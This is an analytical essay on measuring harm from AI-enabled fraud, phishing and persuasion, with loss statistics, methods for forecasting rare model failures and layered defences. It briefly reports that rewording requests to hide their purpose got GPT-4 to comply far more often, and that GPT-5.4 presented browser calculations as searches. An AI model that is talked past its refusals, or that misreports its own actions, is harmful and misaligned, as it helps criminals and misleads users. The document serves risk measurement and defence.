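Most internet users are apparently unharmed each year, although security researchers keep finding ways to attack them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by distinguishing an attack that works on someone from one that is profitable on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

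Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dog's name opens one account in 10,000 and each opened account yields $2,000. Each name is then worth 20 cents on average. If finding a name takes five minutes, the work pays $2.40 an hour before other costs. A red team could truthfully report that the attack works, even though almost nobody would bother to carry it out.

The argument weakens as costs fall. The software in the 2024 phishing test on students could research a person and write to them for about four cents. If it could find dogs' names for the same price, the attacker would make 16 cents per person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested similar software on 7,700 people, and the software's personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones. The advantage was similar whether a person or a model had written the generic email,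 which suggests that the gain came from personal details rather than better prose.

For each demonstrated attack, it therefore helps to compare what the attacker would earn per attempt with what each attempt would cost. If the cost is far above the earnings, the base rate of attempts is probably close to zero and may stay there. If the cost is only slightly above the earnings, a modest price cut could lead criminals to start using an attack they had almost never tried, and past crime figures would not predict the change.

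### How far fraudsters have adopted AI

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to measure how much malicious email AI writes, using emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Nobody can be certain who wrote a given email, but people almost certainly wrote the ones from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any of those that a detector attributes to AI is therefore very likely a false alarm.

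We can use this to correct the later figures. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the old emails and 51% of the new ones. If it catches every AI-written email, the AI share is (51 − 1) / (100 − 1) = 51%. If it catches only 80% of them, the share is (51 − 1) / (80 − 1) = 63%.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 AI wrote 51% of spam and 14% of emails used for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. These figures are good evidence that criminals had adopted AI for writing, but they cover only emails that Barracuda caught, and a lot of spam is advertising rather than fraud.

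A 51% share also doesn't mean that AI caused half the harm. The AI-written emails had fewer mistakes and a more formal style, but they were no more urgent than the others. Some appeared to be reworded versions of the same message. If senders are only polishing generic emails, the experiment on 7,700 people suggests they will get few extra clicks from those who read them. Rewording could still increase reach, r, by getting more emails past spam filters.

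Criminals' discussions suggest that they have adopted generative AI unevenly. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, with 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities by stage of fraud, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering the proceeds. Generative AI had caught on quickly in the communities where members share knowledge, such as hacking skills and fraud techniques, but had barely reached those concerned with later stages, such as attacking banks and laundering money.

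Forum posts can miss real use of AI, because a gang that has automated its conversations has little reason to tell a forum. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) also found little successful use of specialised "Dark AI" products made for criminals. An earlier study of 160 forum threads reached the same conclusion, finding that most of the discussion was about getting mainstream models to cooperate. If criminals rely on the same models as everyone else, estimates of their AI use based on sales of criminal AI tools will be far too low.

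### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
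| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

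Losses involving AI could exceed the $893 million figure, because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. In April 2025, AI wrote 14% of the business email compromise emails that Barracuda detected. If those emails caused a proportional share of losses, they would account for about $427 million of that year's total, but victims mentioned AI in complaints worth only $30 million. The comparison is rough, because Barracuda counts emails it detected and the FBI counts attacks that worked, but a fourteenfold gap is hard to explain if victims usually recognise AI.

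The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment-fraud losses of over $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the same gap would appear if AI played no part in most investment scams.

The FBI's figure of $893 million in losses to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 counts any complaint that contains a reference to AI. It can therefore include losses to a fake AI trading program even if the criminals never used a language model. *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (SecureWorld, 2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". It isn't strictly a minimum, but total losses in which criminals used AI at some point are probably higher, since unrecognised and unreported cases are likely to outnumber mistaken ones.

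The $893 million could be far more or far less than the losses AI added. If nine-tenths of it would have been lost anyway, AI added only $89 million in these cases. But if criminals used AI to cause half of all reported losses, and a tenth of those losses would not have happened without it, AI added about $1 billion. The complaints can't be used to tell these possibilities apart, because victims can't report what the criminal would have done without AI.

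### The fraud that would have happened without AI

A natural way to estimate the missing baseline is to compare losses before and after language models became widely available. Reported losses were $4.2 billion in 2020, $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and $20.9 billion in 2025. If losses would have stayed at their 2022 level without AI, then AI accounts for $10.6 billion of the 2025 losses.

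But losses had been rising even faster before that, by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 compared with about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. If the earlier growth had continued, losses would have reached nearly $40 billion in 2025, and the same method would imply that AI prevented $19 billion of fraud. Neither conclusion is believable, because the pandemic, the popularity of cryptocurrency and people's willingness to complain could all have changed the trend. Cryptocurrency featured in $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses.

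Investigators could make more detailed comparisons by recording whether and when a gang started using AI, and how its staffing and number of victims changed. If the gang had the same number of victims but fewer workers, AI would have increased its profits without directly adding to victims' losses. If it instead kept all its workers and contacted ten times as many people, much of any increase in losses might not have happened without AI.

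### How a few answers can dominate a loss survey

Many victims never complain to the authorities, so researchers also use surveys to estimate losses. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how badly a single answer can distort these estimates. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimated national total.

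The US Federal Trade Commission estimated that identity theft cost $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. The 2006 figure came from a survey of about 5,000 people, and the agency excluded two answers that did not seem to describe genuine identity theft. Including them would have added $37.3 billion, raising the 2006 estimate to about $53 billion and almost eliminating the dip. The agency may well have been right to exclude them, but a trend that depends on two answers is not much use as a base rate.

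Mistakes and lies in fraud surveys tend to inflate estimated losses, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report losing less than nothing. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported victims lost nothing. Victims may also be more willing than others to answer such a survey. If they are five times as likely to respond, the survey will overestimate the number of victims about fivefold.

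A survey about AI fraud would rest on even fewer people. Suppose 2% of 1,000 respondents lost money online and a tenth of those think AI was involved. The estimate of national losses then depends on how much two people remember losing and on their guess that AI was involved. Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring any survey that doesn't publish the median loss as well as the mean, since a mean several times the median suggests that a few answers dominate. In a 2007 phishing survey, for example, the mean was $857 and the median $200.

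The FBI's totals avoid the multiplication problem, because a false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000. Their main weakness is that they leave out everyone who doesn't complain. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, the Federal Trade Commission recorded $7.9 billion in investment-scam losses for 2025, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion. But both agencies rely on victims coming forward, so the similarity of their totals is little evidence about losses reported to neither.

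### Checking a forecast of AI fraud losses

These figures can be used to check whether a forecast is plausible. Suppose someone predicts that AI fraud will cost Americans $40 billion in 2027. Reported losses from all internet crime rose by 26% in 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring them to about $33 billion, which is less than the prediction for AI fraud alone. Losses in complaints mentioning AI would have to grow 45-fold in two years to reach $40 billion.

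The forecast could still be right if it includes unreported losses. If victims report only a tenth of what they lose, $40 billion in actual losses would appear as $4 billion in complaints, or about an eighth of the projected total. A forecaster who relies on unreported losses needs to state the reporting rate and give evidence for it, because assuming a rate of 5% instead of 10% would double the estimate even if the amount of crime stayed the same.

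How the forecaster attributes losses to AI also matters. A forecast that starts with all fraud and raises the growth rate to account for AI is a forecast of total fraud. AI's contribution is only the difference between that forecast and one made at the old growth rate. If fraud would have reached $30 billion without AI, and a forecast of $40 billion in total proves correct, the counterfactual harm from AI is $10 billion.

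## Allowing for differences between people and for rare outcomes

A success rate of 1% could mean that everyone has a 1% chance of falling for a scam, or that one person in a hundred always falls for it and nobody else does. A test on volunteers can give the same average in both cases. But the second case is much worse if a criminal can identify the susceptible people, and a test will miss them if they don't volunteer.

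### Reweighting a test result

To correct for an unrepresentative sample, researchers can estimate the effect in each group separately and then average the groups in their true proportions:

population effect = sum over all groups of (population share × effect in that group)

Suppose 95% of people respond to a scam at a rate of 1%, and the other 5% respond at a rate of 20%. The population average is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. A test whose volunteers all come from the larger group will give an estimate of 1%, about half the true figure. A test that recruits equally from both groups will give an estimate of 10.5%, more than five times too high. An attacker who can find the smaller group and target only them will get a response rate of 20%.

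Attackers can rarely pick out susceptible people perfectly. Suppose a criminal buys a list that contains half of the susceptible group and 5% of everyone else. About a third of the people on the list are susceptible, so the success rate is 7.6%, nearly four times the population average.

The groups may also differ in reach and loss. Suppose 2% of the larger group engage with a message and each victim loses $500, while 10% of the smaller group engage and each victim loses $5,000. Applying the harm equation to each group and adding the results gives an expected loss of $5.10 per message, nearly all of it from the smaller group. Multiplying the population averages (2.4% reach, 1.95% success and a $725 loss) gives 34 cents, about one-fifteenth of that.

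Reweighting works only if the sample includes every group that matters and the people tested respond like the rest of their group. If nobody from the susceptible 5% takes part, no weight can correct for their absence. The second condition often fails because researchers record traits such as age and education, while susceptibility may depend on loneliness, a recent bereavement or whether someone is expecting a parcel. Allcott's predictions for the home energy letters were too high even after he adjusted for detailed information about households.

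Estimates are also imprecise when the sample includes only a few members of a group. If a test includes ten people from the susceptible group and two of them fall for the scam, the 95% interval for that group's rate is 6% to 51%. The population average could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.5%, even if the larger group's rate is known exactly. Large weights magnify this error. Suppose a sample of 1,000 includes only ten people from a group that makes up a fifth of the population. After reweighting to match the population, each of the ten counts about 25 times as much as anyone else, and the result is roughly as precise as one from a representative sample of 215.

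### Political adverts and false news

Differences between people matter less in political persuasion than in fraud. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 American presidential campaign. The adverts had small average effects, and the researchers found no large differences by party, type of advert, or whether a state was a battleground. If an effect ranged only from 4 to 6 points across groups, for example, reweighting the groups could not move the average outside that range, so an unrepresentative sample would distort the estimate by at most 2 points.

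This tendency has exceptions. In the Google DeepMind studies, Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones in most comparisons, and the petition experiments changed opinions most among people who did not already agree. Even if a message affects everyone who sees it similarly, we can't infer from that who sees it.

Some people see far more fake news than others. In *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. The users most likely to engage with these sources were older, conservative and heavy consumers of political news.

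Suppose false articles get a billion views on a platform with 100 million users, an average of ten each. If exposure is as uneven as on Twitter in 2016, a million people see 800 articles each and everyone else sees about two. Multiplying a billion views by the effect of one article on an ordinary volunteer would probably overstate the change in opinion, because the 800th article is unlikely to change a reader's mind as much as the first, and many heavy readers may already believe the claims. But the same calculation could understate other harms, such as violence by a few committed readers.

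### Fraud losses by age

Older people lose more money to fraud, mainly because each victim loses more. The table combines the FBI's totals for 2025 with figures from HousingWire, a property news site, for people aged 60 and over.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67.1 million | $2,100 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |
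| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,699 |

People aged 60 and over made 20% of the complaints and suffered 37% of the losses. They are roughly a quarter of the American population, so they did not complain unusually often. Fox News noted that people in their thirties and forties filed more complaints, but they lost less, $4.6 billion according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026). A test that measured only how often a scam worked could therefore miss most of the difference between age groups.

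It could even rank them in the wrong order. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts reports that people in Illinois made to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Among those aged 19 and under, 41.5% had lost money, with a median loss of $129. Among those aged 80 and over, 16.0% had lost money, but their median loss was $1,500. These percentages leave out everyone who didn't file a report, so they are not success rates. Older people may be more willing to report a scam that failed.

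Losses also vary widely within the older group. More than 12,400 of the older people who complained to the FBI, about 6% of the group, lost over $100,000 each. Together they lost at least $1.24 billion, or 16% of the group's total, and probably far more. *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*, a news summary of a Federal Trade Commission report covering 2024, puts losses above $100,000 at about 68% of the money older people reported losing. An experiment in which 20 older volunteers fell for a scam would probably include only one or two people who could lose that much, which is too few to estimate L.

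AI has not visibly changed how reported losses are divided by age. Older people accounted for $352 million of the $893 million in losses reported in complaints that mentioned AI, according to AARP. That is 39%, close to their 37% share of all losses. The comparison is weak because older victims may be better or worse than younger ones at recognising AI.

### Phishing trials at work

In workplace trials, each employee receives several fake phishing emails without knowing when to expect them, so researchers can compare messages as well as people. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company who each received eight such emails over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, but 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. Either figure could be called the click rate, though the second is almost six times the first.

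The results also suggest that some people are more prone to clicking than others. If every employee had a 5.67% chance of clicking each time, about 37% would have clicked at least once and 7% more than once. Fewer employees actually clicked at all, but 9.8% clicked more than once. Warnings on the emails explain part of this difference, because two-thirds of the employees saw them and clicked less as a result. Allowing for the warnings changes the expected figures to about 35% and 8%, so there were still more repeat clickers than chance would produce.

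*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied 19,789 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation, who received one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The click rate ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. Even the two messages about staff benefits differed fourfold, at 7.6% and 30.8%. If researchers compared an AI-written email about holidays with a human-written one about passwords, they could find that the AI email's click rate was seventeen times as high entirely because of its subject.

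The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. A one-month test would have understated how many people a persistent attacker could reach. Adding up the monthly click rates would have given about 95%, which is too high because many later clicks came from people who had clicked before.

An attacker who needs only one employee's password can succeed with even the weakest message. If 100 employees each independently have a 1.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 84%. The loss then depends on what the password unlocks, and ten clicks may do little more damage than one. For this kind of attack, counting each organisation as one target in the harm equation makes more sense than multiplying clicks by an average loss.

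The age pattern differed from the one in fraud losses. Lain and colleagues found that employees aged 18 and 19 clicked most, and that those in their fifties clicked more than those in their twenties or over 59. People over 60 who still work and use company email may be quite unlike retired people of the same age, so this result does not show that retired people are safe, and giving older employees extra weight would not make them represent retirees. The test on older volunteers in California reached retired people but had no younger group for comparison.

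Each of these trials took place at a single employer. *Different Seas Different Phishes (2025)* describes a broader design, with 68,743 emails sent to 36 organisations over 45 months, which lets researchers check whether click rates in one sector hold in others.

### When a test finds no victims

Suppose researchers test a chatbot on 100 people and none of them comes to harm. If each person independently has a probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing no harm among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

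(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 people the bound is about 3%, or 30 million people among a billion users. The test is therefore compatible with anything from no victims to 30 million. To lower the bound to 1,000 victims in a billion, researchers would have to test three million people and find no harm.

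The 30 million figure is an upper bound, not a forecast. It is large because a test on 100 people can rule out so little, and the same test would give the same bound for a harmless product like a calculator. Other evidence, such as hospital records or data from earlier versions of the chatbot, may make a rate near 3% extremely implausible.

The rule also works only if the 100 people are a random sample of the users. If the vulnerable 5% in the earlier example never volunteer, the bound applies only to the other 95%. If each volunteer has one conversation, the bound is on harm per conversation, and someone who uses the chatbot every day for a year has many more chances to be harmed.

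### Forecasting the worst queries

Testing a model's replies is easier than testing people, because researchers can repeat the same query thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this repetition to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

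A test that records one reply to each query produces only successes and failures. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. One query might produce dangerous instructions once in a million replies and another once in 10,000. Neither is likely to fail in a small test, but the second is much closer to failing. The method has five steps:

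1. Collect a set of test queries, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a poison.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query by sampling many replies or by using the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
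5. Extend the line to the share that matters after release, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of a few standard distributions. If they follow the Gumbel distribution, these points fall roughly on a line. The theory doesn't guarantee this for language models, so Jones and colleagues checked it against their data.

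As an invented example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the points lie on a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one fails on a single try | Source |
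|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Many queries that are each unlikely to fail can together make a failure likely. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the riskiest query, using the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the line for the extreme ones.

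They checked their forecasts against results from far more queries than the method used. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, some with only 100 queries, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

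A tenfold error is acceptable for deciding whether a failure is likely to happen hundreds of times or hardly ever, but too large for estimating harm in dollars. Most of the misuse tests also measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, not of useful instructions in general. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

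### When deployment queries differ from test queries

The method of Jones and colleagues assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Reweighting relies on a similar assumption. If a rare type of query is far more dangerous than the rest and the test includes no queries of that type, the ten highest scores won't reflect that danger.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, even on prompts from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though there were only eight times as many deployment prompts as test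 prompts.

They identify two causes of such errors. The points may bend away from a straight line beyond the range of the test, or the test may lack the kind of prompt that produces the worst results. They propose training models to make their rare failures easier to predict. In two artificial settings, a password game and a simulated maze with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. The approach is promising for developers, but it can't help someone forecast the failures of a model that has already been released.

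Evidence on ordinary use is more encouraging. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed a reply and had a newer model write a replacement. They used the share of unwanted replacements to predict the share of unwanted replies after the newer model's release. Across several releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

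The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The researchers predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error appears to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real service, which can include the tools and the way the system generates replies. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. So ordinary users' prompts did not change enough between these two versions to ruin a forecast. The same can't be assumed of attackers, who deliberately change their prompts when a model refuses.

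The simulation was not clearly better than assuming that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. It did better on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was clearer for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day on a service that handled a billion messages a day. To find rarer failures, researchers have to make them more common in the test and then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions (2026)* describes one way to do this. Researchers create an unsafe version of a model, sample its replies and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce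 it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a reply.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare failures in stages. They generate artificial prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme replies, and try similar prompts to find even more extreme replies. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the probability of the final behaviour is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. They used this method to study needlessly long and repetitive replies, with as few as 200 tests. But the probabilities changed a lot when they generated the prompts differently, and they warn against treating these probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

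### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

A very small percentage of a chatbot's users can be a large number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts weekly users at more than 800 million. Of 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

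These numbers measure the share of users who show signs of distress, not the harm caused by the model. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were already distressed. OpenAI points out that mental illness and emotional distress exist in every society.

The numbers could also include many false alarms. Suppose that 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and that OpenAI's system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.11% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users in total, of whom only about 27% would be planning suicide. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges it has to accept some false positives to detect enough of the real cases. The system also misses some cases, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate.

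Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people reappear. The yearly share is 0.15% if the same users show signs of suicidal planning every week, and nearly 8% if they are different people each week. The true share must lie between these extremes, as it did for the employees who clicked on phishing emails month after month.

Multiplying the 1.2 million people by the model's failure rate in safety tests does not give a reliable estimate of harm. An updated GPT-5 gave an unsatisfactory reply in 9% of OpenAI's difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, which would imply 108,000 badly handled users a week. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models tended to fail on them, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The clinicians who rated the replies also agreed with one another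 only 71% to 77% of the time, and even a clearly bad reply doesn't always make someone's condition worse.

Tests of single replies can also miss dangerous conversations. In later work on self-harm and violence, OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be spread across many messages that look ordinary on their own. A model could pass a test of each reply and still encourage a dangerous belief over several weeks.

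Estimating counterfactual harm would require comparing outcomes among similar people who used different versions of the chatbot, or none. Suppose one version raises the risk of a serious outcome among the 1.2 million people from 10 to 11 in 10,000. That would be 120 additional cases, but a randomised trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the chatbot instead persuaded some people to call a crisis line, the counterfactual harm could be negative, but OpenAI's figures would still include the same 1.2 million people.

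## Allowing for the response of defenders

A test without active defenders measures how often an attack works once it has reached someone and nobody interferes. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but using the result to forecast harm assumes that everyone who could stop the attack does nothing. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* gives a historical example. In the 19th century an assassin had to get close to an American president, and accurate long-range rifles later removed that obstacle. Predicting a large rise in assassinations would have been a mistake, because it would have ignored how bodyguards could respond. The extra protection costs money, though, and a count of assassinations doesn't include that cost.

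### Following a scam through the defences

The first defence against an AI-written scam is the model's refusal to write it, but a criminal can try several models, and refusal rates depend heavily on wording. GPT-4 complied with 13% of the openly criminal requests that Lukošiūtė and Swanda took from an existing benchmark, and with 99% of their own requests, which asked for technical help that an attacker could use but did not mention the purpose.

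Next, a developer can ban the account of a customer who writes scams, and a bank can require account holders to provide a selfie that matches an identity document. Filters then block some of the messages. Australian phone companies reported blocking 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025, according to *Targeting scams* (2026), an annual report from the government's National Anti-Scam Centre. The share blocked is unknown because nobody counted the scams that got through.

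If the message links to a fake website, somebody may get the site taken down. The centre referred over 8,400 web addresses for removal in 2025, with a success rate of 89.6%. It estimates that this prevented A$89.4 million in losses, based on the average loss people report per address. The estimate is probably too high, because criminals have often used a site to defraud people before anyone reports it, and they can open another.

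People who do receive the message may recognise the scam. If they don't, their bank can warn them that the account name doesn't match, or hold the payment. Reimbursement rules help less directly. A refund only moves the loss from the victim to the bank, but having to pay refunds gives banks a stronger reason to stop scam payments.

Suppose criminals try to send a million messages. The shares below are invented. Each is the share of those messages that a defence would stop if it were the only one in place.

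| Defence | Term in the harm equation | Share stopped | Messages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | N | 50% | 500,000 |
| Account checks | N | 20% | 400,000 |
| Spam filters | r | 90% | 40,000 |
| Website removal | r | 50% | 20,000 |
| Wary users | s | 98% | 400 |
| Bank holds | s | 50% | 200 |

The scam has 200 victims. A demonstration that switched off the model's safeguards and had volunteers read every message would account for only one defence, the users' own caution. It would find a success rate of 2%, which implies 20,000 victims, 100 times the actual number.

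### When defences fail together

Multiplying the shares assumes that a message which beats one defence is no more likely than any other to beat the next. In practice, a gang that can get round a model's refusals probably knows how to get past a spam filter too. Suppose skilled gangs send a fifth of the messages:

| Defence | Skilled gangs: stopped | Left | Everyone else: stopped | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
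| Messages attempted | | 200,000 | | 800,000 |
| Model refusals | 0% | 200,000 | 62.5% | 300,000 |
| Account checks | 0% | 200,000 | 25% | 225,000 |
| Spam filters | 60% | 80,000 | 97.5% | 5,625 |
| Website removal | 10% | 72,000 | 60% | 2,250 |
| Wary users | 94% | 4,320 | 99% | 23 |
| Bank holds | 10% | 3,888 | 60% | 9 |

Each defence still stops the same share of all messages as before, but there are now about 3,900 victims instead of 200. The demonstration's figure of 20,000 is therefore about five times too high, instead of a hundred times. In the extreme case, the 2% of messages that fool their readers would also get past every other defence, and there would be 20,000 victims, as the demonstration predicted.

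Anyone who treats block rates from separate tests as independent is likely to underestimate harm. It is safer to test each defence on the messages that got past the earlier ones.

### A high test score and a moderate risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda show how an alarming score can lead to a milder judgement of risk. They wrote 100 requests based on a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as searching a computer for passwords. Three leading models of the time complied with at least 90% of the requests, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%.

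The researchers then considered what an attacker would gain from a chatbot that answered single questions. It saved some time, but it didn't make attacks much cheaper or let one person attack many more targets. Users still needed technical knowledge, and the researchers saw no reason to think the answers would help them evade existing defences. They reasoned that the risk was moderate, but had no estimate of losses to check this against.

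Later models have made that opinion outdated. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more if a freely available model without safety training scored much higher, or if software automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Models in late 2026 can carry out long attacks on simulated networks unaided, so an attacker no longer has to know which question to ask next. The researchers' questions about cost, skill and evasion still apply, but the answers for a 2024 chatbot are of little use for judging a current agent.

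### Warnings and labels

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which way the model would argue made no detectable difference.

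The 48% is an average of proportional reductions. The warnings reduced the change by about 2.1 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of only a quarter. The two calculations probably weight the two experiments differently, so a forecaster could reasonably use a range from a quarter to a half. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, and its effect may fade once people have seen it many times.

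Telling people they are talking to an AI does much less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot in July 2026, a week before EU rules began requiring chatbots to identify themselves. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, the effect fell to 6.3 points. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave most of them no new information. The experiment couldn't test whether a label makes people ignore a chatbot, because everyone had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

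Labels on written messages had equally little effect in a 2024 experiment on 1,601 Americans. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found a difference of 0.1 points between labelled and unlabelled messages, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes some earlier studies that found a penalty for AI authorship, but several of them measured how people rated the message or its source, which is a poor guide to whether anyone changed their mind.

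Labels seem to matter more for pictures than for arguments. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Unlike an argument, which can be sound whoever wrote it, a photograph is evidence only if the event took place in front of a camera.

Even then, a warning doesn't remove the whole effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of an official admitting to a bribe. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after a warning that the video was fake, and −0.29 among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect. Each group had only 34 to 48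 people, and some participants may have treated the video as part of a fictional story rather than as evidence.

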